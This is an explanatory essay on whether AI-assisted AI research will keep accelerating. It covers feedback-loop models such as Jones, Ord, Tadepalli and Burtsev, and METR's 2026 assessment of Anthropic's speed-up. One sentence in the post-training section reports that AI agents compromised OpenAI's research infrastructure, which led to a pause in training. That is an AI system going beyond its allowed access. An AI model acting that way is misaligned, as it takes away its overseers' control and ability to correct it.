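# Will AI-assisted AI development keep accelerating, and where is the limit?

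## How AI systems help to build their successors

AI-assisted AI development is the use of existing AI models in the research and engineering that produce new ones. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build their models in rounds. Researchers try out ideas, train a new model with those that work, test it, and then use it to help develop the next one. For most of the field's history, people did all of the research and engineering themselves. As of late 2026, AI models write most of the code at the leading laboratories, run a good share of the experiments and fix much of what breaks.

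If this year's model cuts two months from the development of next year's, the more capable new model might cut four months from the development of its own successor. It might also cut only one, because developers have already made the easy improvements and the remaining ones take more work to find. Does each model take less time to develop than the last, and if so, for how many generations?

### One development cycle

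The steps of a development cycle overlap, and a failure in any of them can delay the rest. AI has taken over far more of some steps than of others.

A cycle begins with a decision about what to try, such as a change in the network's design, a different mix of training data, or a way to do the arithmetic with less compute. People still make these decisions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the output of the company's coding agents (models that write and run code over many steps with little supervision) by kind of research work. Every kind grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the total. Models do better at the small decisions inside a project. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test on 129 moments from real research sessions, chosen because the researcher had taken a wrong turn. Claude, Anthropic's model, was given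 the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A second copy of Claude, which had been shown how the session ended, then compared the proposal with what the researcher had done. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. On 127 other moments, at which the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time.

AI has advanced furthest in writing code. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, and engineers there increasingly state a goal and check the result. Reviewing the code has become a bottleneck, so an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change for bugs. Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chat site. Longer tasks still often need human help. When OpenAI's agents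 succeeded at tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the cases.

The next step is to run small experiments, because a full-sized training run is too expensive to use for testing a guess. Models can outperform skilled people at this work once someone has set the goal and the way to score it. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small language model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The 52-fold figure depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code had, as Anthropic points out, so the comparison with the researcher is more informative than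 the figure itself.

In a freer trial, Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and roughly $18,000 of computing. Their result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. The agents also relied on people to choose the problem and write the scoring rule they optimised for.

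The large training run then combines the most successful ideas in one model. It occupies many chips for a long time, and a fault can waste a lot of both. AI agents now monitor these runs and diagnose faults. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the machines and a little context. Claude tested one setting at a time and found the debugging option responsible in about two hours, instead of the usual two or three days. Humans still decide whether to enlarge or stop a run. Better debugging reduces only the time lost to faults, not the time the chips need for the computation itself.

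A model straight from this run can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training makes it useful, partly through worked examples and partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. Agents can do a modest version of this job. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's *Automating AI Research* cites PostTrainBench, a test in which agents post-train small, freely available models to raise their benchmark scores. The best agents had reached 25 to 28% by April 2026, compared with 51% for the developers' own versions, though stronger agents have come out since. People can also halt this step. In July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

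Much of the testing runs automatically. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes an audit of the model's behaviour across thousands of simulated scenarios. METR (2026), an outside non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to Opus 5.5 for ten working days and tested it on five tasks, including a low-budget version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. People still decide what is worth testing, and models are not yet much help with that. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the resulting evaluations useful.

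Once a laboratory has a new model, it uses it to help build the next one, often before the public has access. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Peter Wildeford's rough estimate that AI companies run their models on 10,000 times the computing power an ordinary user gets. At OpenAI in mid-August 2026, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in the research organisation. This figure counts all running time, whether or not the work was useful. OpenAI describes its system as a "research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 states that the model "remains far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers".

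### Inputs and effective compute

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the inputs used to find better methods from those used to train the next model. Finding better methods takes human researchers, chips to run AI agents, and experiment compute, which is the computing power for trying out ideas. Those methods, together with training compute and data, determine how capable the next model is. By one estimate the paper cites, OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. A laboratory with excellent automated researchers but no spare chips would therefore be unable to test most of their ideas.

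Better methods raise algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little training compute is needed to reach a given level of capability. Efficiency doubles when half the compute is enough. The training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, halving about every nine months. Across the field, efficiency grows between threefold and tenfold a year, according to most of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect. The range is wide partly because the estimates cover different parts of training, and partly because outsiders can only guess at the compute used for models since 2024.

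Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a laboratory increases its training compute from 100 to 400 units in a year, while research makes its methods four times as efficient. Its effective compute grows from 100 to 1,600, which is four doublings, two from chips and two from research. If AI doubled the pace of research, efficiency would double four times in the year instead of twice, and effective compute would reach 6,400, or six doublings. Effective compute would grow only one and a half times as fast, because the supply of chips would grow no faster than before. To make it grow twice as fast, research would have to go three times as fast. Ajeya Cotra (2026) makes this point about Anthropic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, and estimates that research would have to go perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast.

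### Two measures of capability

Effective compute describes what goes into a model. For what comes out, researchers lean on two measures, and both have gaps that matter here.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. Models from different years are rarely run on all the same tests, because a good test becomes too easy within a year or two, so the index links models through the tests they share. A single score does not show which tasks a model is better or worse at. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy, and the narrow ones could improve rapidly without the broad ones. The score also does not measure how much more research a model ten points higher can do.

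Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, which also draws on internal benchmarks. *Over eight months of progress in two* cautions that its scores are therefore not directly comparable with the public ones. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found, in Cotra's summary, that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before. The measurement it reports comes from the internal index, and Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

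METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. It was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. In November 2026, METR extended its set of tasks and published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models now have a time horizon of about a working week, and that this figure doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

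Individual time-horizon estimates can be very imprecise. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the twelve-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At the time, METR had few very long tasks, had often guessed how long they would take a person, and was running out of tasks that the model failed. The November extension addresses some of these problems, but it does less about a deeper one, which is that the measure works best on tasks with checkable results. A one-week horizon does not mean that a model could replace a researcher for a week, because researchers spend some of their time deciding what to do next.

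Anthropic's index and the time horizon also support each other less than they seem to. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd noted that the two correlate well and suspected that both depend heavily on agentic coding. If so, their agreement mostly confirms that models are getting better at coding.

### Good's argument and the meanings of "recursive self-improvement"

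The classic argument for runaway AI improvement comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that a machine that surpassed people in every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

Machines that design better successors need not produce an intelligence explosion. If the first machine designs one that is 10% better, that one designs a third that is 5% better again, and the gain keeps halving, then every machine designs a better successor, as I. J. Good supposed, but none is ever more than 22% better than the first. Good showed that improvement could continue without people. An explosion also requires each improvement to speed up research more than the growing difficulty of the next one slows it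 down. Whether that happens is an empirical question that Good's argument does not settle.

Most people now call the loop "recursive self-improvement", but they use the term in at least four different ways. In a note on METR's website, two of the economists who wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* list some of them. Some people, including Elon Musk, use the term whenever a model's abilities help to make better models, and by that standard recursive self-improvement is already here.

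Anthropic reserves the term for full automation, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor. Cunningham and colleagues add that even when AI could do research alone, just as well as people and at the same cost, regulation or slow adoption may keep people employed in it.

Acceleration is self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up because AI improves AI, while the number of researchers, the supply of chips and other outside inputs stay fixed. Full automation does not guarantee this, because a laboratory with no human researchers would still slow down if good ideas became scarce faster than its models got better at finding them. Self-sustaining acceleration could also happen without full automation, if people still chose the projects but AI sped up everything else by more each round.

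"Intelligence explosion" usually means very rapid growth of this self-reinforcing kind, but some economists, including Cunningham and colleagues, use the term only for capabilities that become infinite in finite time. Growth can accelerate without reaching that point. Suppose that every round improves the model by the same percentage. If the first round takes twelve months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into two years, and capability becomes infinite in the equations. If the rounds instead take twelve months, then six, four, three, and so on (twelve divided by the number of the round), each is still shorter than the last, but the total time grows without limit, so capability stays finite at every date.

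## When a feedback loop speeds up and when it fades

Whether development cycles keep getting shorter depends on whether the AI workforce grows fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of research. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson from the research non-profit Forethought, illustrates this with an imaginary laboratory in which AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips.

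Progress speeds up if each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as much work as the last, and fades if it takes more. Suppose a set of chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough new ideas to double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, two researchers finish the six in three months, and four researchers finish the eighteen in four and a half. Progress fades because the work triples each time while the workforce only doubles. If the work instead grows by half each time, from two papers to three and then to four and a half, the doublings take two months, then one and a half, then a little over one. Research still gets harder, but progress speeds up because the workforce grows faster than the work.

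### The Jones model

Economists describe the same contest with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain long-run economic growth. Applied to AI, and with the units chosen to keep it short, it reads:

dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how much it rises per unit of time. R is research effort, roughly the number of human and AI researchers at work.

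The exponent λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well researchers work in parallel. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. At λ = 0.5, it makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) is greater than 0 and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, R^λ / A^β. With a fixed staff, R stays the same while A rises, so growth slows. At β = 1, for example, the growth rate halves every time efficiency doubles. A laboratory can keep growth steady only by hiring. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note that steady progress in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development has also taken more and more research labour.

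How much more research effort is needed depends on both exponents. If efficiency doubles, A^β rises by a factor of 2^β, and R^λ has to rise by the same factor to keep growth steady. Research effort must therefore double β/λ times for each doubling of efficiency. Equivalently, each doubling of research effort yields λ/β doublings of efficiency. This ratio is the returns to research, r. Research effort here means the total over the years, since doubling the staff does not immediately double efficiency.

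So far people have supplied the effort. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, works through what happens when AI supplies it instead. The amount of AI labour is the number of chips multiplied by the efficiency with which they run AI researchers. If the number of chips is fixed, R rises in proportion to A, and putting A in place of R gives:

dA/dt = A^(1+λ−β)

The growth rate is now A^(λ−β). It rises with A if λ is greater than β, which is to say if r is greater than 1. If r is exactly 1, the larger workforce and the harder problems cancel out, and efficiency keeps growing at a constant rate. Below 1, growth fades. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent 1+λ−β, which passes 1 at the same point but otherwise has different values.)

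The substitution assumes that gains in training efficiency can stand in for gains in running efficiency. Researchers usually measure algorithmic efficiency by the compute needed to train a model, but the size of an AI workforce depends on the compute needed to run one. The two have often improved together, though a better training method may make the finished model more capable without reducing the compute needed to run it. Forethought counts that gain in capability as a doubling if it adds as much research output as running twice as many copies would.

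### Doubling times

Suppose that λ is 1, that nothing else limits research, and that the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. The workforce has also doubled by then, which halves the time that work takes, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

| r | Work per doubling, compared with the last | First five doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
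|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 6, 8.1, 10.9, 14.6, 19.7 | 27 years |
| 1 | 2 times | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times | 6, 5.3, 4.8, 4.2, 3.8 | 3.1 years |

The three cases differ greatly over ten doublings but are hard to tell apart at the start. After one year, efficiency has risen 3.4-fold at r = 0.7, 4-fold at r = 1 and 4.4-fold at r = 1.2. Estimates of efficiency growth are far too imprecise to distinguish these figures.

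A fading loop can still be fast for a while. Forethought considers a laboratory that has just automated all its research and doubles its efficiency in the first month. At r = 0.7, each further doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Efficiency still rises about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Whether r exceeds 1 determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but the length of the first doubling matters just as much over the first year or two.

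When researchers duplicate each other's work, the feedback loop speeds up or fades more gradually, but the threshold between the two stays the same. At λ = 0.5 and r = 1.2, for example, the second doubling takes 5.7 months instead of 5.3.

### Why the series never reaches its end

At r = 1.2, the doubling times shrink fast enough that infinitely many doublings would take only about 55 months in total. The first ten take 38 months, and all the rest take the remaining 17. Taken literally, this calculation implies that efficiency becomes infinite in the fifth year.

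Ord doubts that anyone who works on these models believes this. By the 47th doubling, efficiency would be about 70 trillion times its starting level, and the laboratory would have less than a day to find, test and apply the next set of improvements. A round of development takes some minimum time, and there is presumably a best possible algorithm for any job. As methods approach that limit, improvements become scarce, r drops below 1, and growth slows.

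In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) give the example of world population, which for a long time grew faster as it got larger, because more people could both farm more land and think of better ways to farm it. The population took about 1,100 years to grow from 200 million to 400 million, then 660 years to double again, and the next three doublings took 140, 60 and 40 years. Extrapolating this trend in 1960 would have predicted an infinite population before long. Instead, growth slowed, and the accelerating curve that had fit many centuries turned out to be the lower part of an S-curve.

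Ord takes the same view of models of AI progress that reach infinity. They may describe progress well for a while, perhaps through a very large gain in capability over a short time, before something outside the equation takes over. Whether a model reaches infinity also depends on the exact form of its equation. The Jones model uses a power of A, and any constant r above 1 leads to infinity at a definite date. If dA/dt were instead A times its logarithm, growth would accelerate forever, but efficiency would still be finite at every date. Nobody has data that could distinguish these forms, so a predicted date for infinity carries little information beyond the fact that r is above 1.

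### More copies and better models

The Jones equation counts all research effort in a single number, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that this is implausible, because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Similarly, greater efficiency lets a laboratory run more copies of a model, but extra copies don't help with a task that the model cannot do.

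Tadepalli therefore divides research into many tasks, all of them necessary, and tracks progress in both efficiency, which is the amount of research a unit of computing power yields on the tasks AI can do, and capability, which is the share of tasks AI can do. Suppose people still have to do a tenth of the tasks, and extra work on the other nine-tenths cannot make up for them. Even with unlimited AI labour, research could then go at most ten times as fast as with people alone, and only if everyone moved to the remaining tenth. Once AI can do 99% of the tasks, the limit rises to a hundredfold. Tadepalli's formula lets work on one task partly make up for another, which raises the limits but does not remove them.

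Progress in capability is not enough by itself either. If a model can do more kinds of task but uses no less compute on each, the same chips have to cover more work. Capability and efficiency each have their own r, and research keeps accelerating indefinitely only if both exceed 1. In the long run, the lower r determines the pace. On Tadepalli's estimates, the r for efficiency is more likely to fall short of 1.

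In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some share of the tasks, but progress can still accelerate indefinitely if that share shrinks fast enough. Researchers can already try to measure how fast it shrinks. Forethought's analysis instead starts from full automation, which is simpler to model but has not happened yet. Tadepalli's model leaves out compute for experiments and training, so it shows when AI labour can replace human labour, but not whether chips for experiments would then run short.

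### Adding up the loops

Cunningham and colleagues give a more general condition that does not depend on the exact form of the Jones equation. They describe each link in a loop by its elasticity, the percentage by which its output rises when its input rises by 1%. If 1% more efficiency makes models 2% more capable on some scale, that link has an elasticity of 2. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities of its links. Progress accelerates by itself if the strengths of all the loops add up to more than 1.

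The basic model has two feedback loops. In the first, the efficiency researchers have already reached affects how much more they can add with the same effort. The strength of this loop in the Jones model is 1−β. In the second, higher efficiency makes AI models more capable, and more capable models find improvements faster.

To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose the direct loop has a strength of 0.3. In the AI loop, 1% more efficiency makes models 2% more capable, and 1% more capability speeds up improvement by 0.3%. The AI loop then has a strength of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, and the total is 0.9, so progress fades. If only the last link changes, because models become more useful for research and 1% more capability now speeds up improvement by 0.4%, the AI loop strengthens to 0.8 and the total rises to 1.1, so progress accelerates.

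The threshold is 1 because the growth rate is the yearly improvement as a share of current efficiency. If both rise by 1%, the growth rate stays the same. It rises only if the yearly improvement grows by more than 1% for each 1% gain in efficiency. When AI labour rises in proportion to efficiency, as in Ord's version, the total is 1−β+λ, which exceeds 1 exactly when r does.

The rule helps explain why most feedback loops in technology do not keep accelerating. Chan and colleagues point out that better computer chips have long powered the tools engineers use to design the next chips. But people did most of the design work, so better tools improved only part of the process. AI may differ because it can take over a growing share of the work that improves it.

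Cunningham and colleagues allow for links to change in strength. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, because the early models were of no use to researchers. Links can also weaken, for instance when a laboratory runs short of chips for experiments. A total above 1 this year therefore may not stay above 1 next year.

### Growth spurts and narrow capability

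AI will probably improve some parts of model training much more than others, and Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" as a result. Suppose a training run takes 100 units of compute, 50 for each of two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. The first time AI halves the compute that process uses, the total falls to 75 units and overall efficiency rises by a third. The second halving brings the total to 62.5, a gain of a fifth, and the third brings it to about 56, a gain of a ninth. Even if AI improves that process faster and faster, overall efficiency can never more than double, because the other process always takes 50 units. The spurt ends unless AI begins to improve the other process too.

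A spurt can also end because a process is close to its limit. Kernels are the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip. If they run at 50% efficiency, neither people nor AI can more than double that. Other algorithms have improved by factors of thousands and may still be far from their limits. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that AI helps most where results take few resources to check, as in work to make an existing model cheaper to run, and less with new network designs, which take many resources to test. A year of rapid gains in kernels would therefore be weak evidence that gains would stay rapid the following year.

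The loop could also accelerate progress in narrow capabilities alone, because the condition for acceleration depends only on capabilities that help to find better algorithms. Progress in broad capabilities would accelerate too if each gain in efficiency improved them as much as the last one did, but later gains might improve them less. For example, models could be better than people at optimising algorithms and still lack the data to learn how to run a factory.

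Cunningham and colleagues consider such a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would probably include software, games and much of mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It might not stay narrow, because a system that searches only for better benchmark scores could find an algorithm that learns from very few examples, which would help in almost every field.

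### A reproduction number for improvements

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, arrives at a similar threshold by following a single improvement from one development cycle to the next. Suppose that a laboratory's models become slightly better at research. The better models help to build their successors, which are then better at research as well. Burtsev's question is whether the gain is larger or smaller when it comes back. The answer is a reproduction number, much like the one in epidemiology for how many people each infected person infects:

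reproduction number = χ · a / σ

The letter a stands for the extra research productivity that better models could bring if the laboratory made full use of them. χ (chi) is the share of this gain that survives review, testing and training and reaches the successor, and σ (sigma) is how much harder further progress becomes after the same step forward. If better models could raise productivity by 20%, 60% of that gets through, and research becomes 10% harder, then aχ/σ is 12/10, or 1.2, and the gain grows from cycle to cycle. If the models are just as good but a backlog in code review, such as Anthropic has had, lets only 40% through, the ratio drops to 0.8 and the gain dies away.

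When the reproduction number is just above 1, each gain grows only slightly per cycle, so the effect looks like an ordinary good year. A loop can thus become self-amplifying before any curve of AI progress bends upwards. A laboratory can also progress faster by hiring more people and buying more chips, but in Burtsev's basic model this does not change the reproduction number, because the laboratory also uses up the easy improvements faster. The shape of a progress curve is therefore poor evidence of whether a loop is self-amplifying. Burtsev would instead measure, over several cycles, how much each gain in AI's research ability adds to the next.

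The length of a cycle limits how fast a gain can grow. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a six-month cycle, the gain can grow by at most 44% a year, however many researchers and chips the laboratory has.

AI help can bring human-level AI years closer even if self-amplification is temporary or never begins. Burtsev simulated a world in which AI gives no help with AI research and broadly human-level AI arrives after 24 years. With weak help, it arrives after about 21 years, although the reproduction number never rises above 1, the threshold for self-amplification. With stronger help, it arrives after about 13 years, and the number is slightly above 1 for a time but falls back below it well before then. These times are not forecasts, because Burtsev took the 24 years from surveys that gave much later dates than many researchers now expect, and chose the strength of the feedback for illustration.

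Several laboratories can form a self-amplifying loop together even if none has one alone. Suppose a gain at either of two laboratories leads, one cycle later, to a further gain 0.7 times as large at the same laboratory and another 0.4 times as large at the other, through published papers, shared tools and staff who change jobs. Within one laboratory, gains would fade because 0.7 is well below 1. Across both, the total grows by a factor of 1.1 each cycle, which a company that measured only its own loop would miss.

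### Money and chips as a second loop

All these examples hold the number of chips fixed or leave it out of the loop. In practice, better models earn more money, which buys more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this economic loop with a technological one, in which progress in one field of research makes research in other fields more productive. Growth accelerates if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

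More money buys more chips for training the next model, which makes it more capable even if the algorithms stay the same. Money also pays for experiment compute and for running more AI researchers, both of which lead to better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues also include data, because a growing economy produces more of it and a growing company can afford to buy more.

The strengths of the loops add up here too. If the loop through algorithms has a strength of 0.75, after allowing for the growing difficulty of research, and the loops through money add 0.4, the total of 1.15 is above the threshold, although neither would produce acceleration alone. In principle, the economic loop could even be sufficient by itself, without any new ideas about algorithms. More capable AI would raise economic output, higher output would pay for more training compute, and more compute would make AI more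 capable.

The loop can run through the whole economy or through a single company. Cunningham and colleagues think the company loop is already under way, since a developer with better models can afford more chips long before AI's effects appear in national statistics. But investors still fund most of developers' spending, so the strength of the loop depends on what investors expect as well as on what customers pay. If investors lost confidence, the loop could weaken even while models kept improving.

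Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. In it, growth becomes infinite within six years when software research is fully automated but only 5% of the work in other sectors is. Tasks that are hard to automate do not change this result if automation advances fast enough. As with the 55-month series, the real process would not reach infinity. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that software research is fully automated.

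Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill split the hardware loop into two. In one, AI designs better chips, and in the other, AI and robots build more of them. They add the r values of these loops to that of software, and guess that each hardware loop is more likely than the software loop to have an r above 1 by itself. A strong loop can still be slow. A lab can use a better algorithm almost at once, but a new chip factory takes years to build.

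## How much AI sped up AI research in 2025 and 2026

Estimating the numbers in these models requires data from inside an AI laboratory, which outsiders rarely see. METR has seen the most so far. Its staff spent the late summer and autumn of 2026 at Anthropic, studying whether the company's AI models were improving faster than before and how much of any change was due to AI. Their assessment, published on 5 November, found that the pace of improvement had roughly doubled and that AI was probably the main reason. Both findings are uncertain, and Anthropic withheld much of the evidence for them.

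### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied the company's records of benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI. The work lasted from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

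METR relied on Anthropic's records of how its unreleased models scored and when most employees could first use each model. It did not test the models itself, as Brinsa explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). The dates of employee access matter because a model can help with research for months before its release, or without ever being released. A timeline based on public launches would place progress too late and omit some models.

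Most of the METR team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A rate of 1.3 times or 3 times the old one would not have surprised them. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described the result more broadly, saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly. METR's finding covers only tasks with a clear goal and a gradable result, and METR is unsure how far the gains extend to other work.

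The part of the case that METR could publish rests on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or method, both of which greatly affect the estimate.

An index of this kind must place easy and hard tests on a single scale, and the scores alone do not determine how far apart the hard tests should be. Recent models get nearly everything right on the easier tests, so they differ mainly on the hard ones, and the more widely the scale spaces those, the faster recent progress looks. Under other assumptions about how difficulty is distributed, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

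The estimate also depends on which models are included. Adding the newer internal models raised it from about 1.7 to about 1.9. They also make it harder to argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old rate, a reading that Mowshowitz notes the public models alone could support. When METR added models from all developers, however, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. If the earlier scores were too low, they make the acceleration look larger than it was.

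The published numbers therefore make some acceleration likely, but they are little help in estimating its size. METR's estimate of "about twice" also relies on evidence that it was not allowed to publish.

### What caused the acceleration

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident the acceleration is not explained by faster growth in training compute. METR had Anthropic's figures for training compute, including the amounts used for reinforcement learning. Bigger training runs are the obvious explanation other than AI, but training compute was already growing before October 2025, so it can explain a faster pace only if its growth sped up. A company that quadruples its training compute every year gets the same two doublings of effective compute from it each year.

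Other causes are harder to exclude. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI help they now tried far more ideas. The staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI. METR judged that other factors probably played a large role in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. METR calls this subjective estimate substantially uncertain.

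The 80% is AI's share of the increase in pace. If the pace of progress doubled from 1 to 2, AI supplied 0.8 of the increase, and Anthropic would have reached 1.2 without it. Progress in October would then have been about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. This comparison leaves out any help AI already gave during the baseline period, which includes the first eight months of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

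Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is below half. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training, but laboratories also need experiment compute. If AI helps researchers to produce more ideas, the company has a strong incentive to buy more chips to test them on. Tadepalli uses an equation from Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

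labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Doubling both labour and compute would double the pace of progress, while doubling labour alone would make it about 1.5 times as fast. In that case, some of the speedup METR attributes to AI labour would be due to compute.

Tadepalli's lower share is the relevant one for judging whether acceleration can sustain itself, because self-sustaining acceleration has to work with a fixed supply of chips. If AI was the reason for buying the chips, though, it is fair to say that AI caused the acceleration at Anthropic in 2026.

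METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". So far, AI has contributed mostly by helping people work faster.

### Bottlenecks and redactions

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, so readers cannot tell which bottlenecks METR examined or how close any of them was to slowing the work. This matters because a shortage of experiment compute would have very different consequences from a backlog in human review.

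METR explains that the terms of the assessment allowed Anthropic to remove any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures of model development and forecasts. The estimates of algorithmic progress are especially important because they would show more directly than any benchmark whether research itself had become faster. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, adds that the reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration are also missing.

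Anthropic's reason for the redactions is that the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the unpublished case is stronger than the published one. That may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it.

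METR disclosed other limits on the work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

### Anthropic's estimate of its own speed-up

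Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 estimated that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Its central estimate was a factor just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated a 1.97-fold acceleration from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

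The distinction matters because Anthropic uses a factor of two as a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing the risks of its models. According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July 2026, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if automation is a plausible cause.

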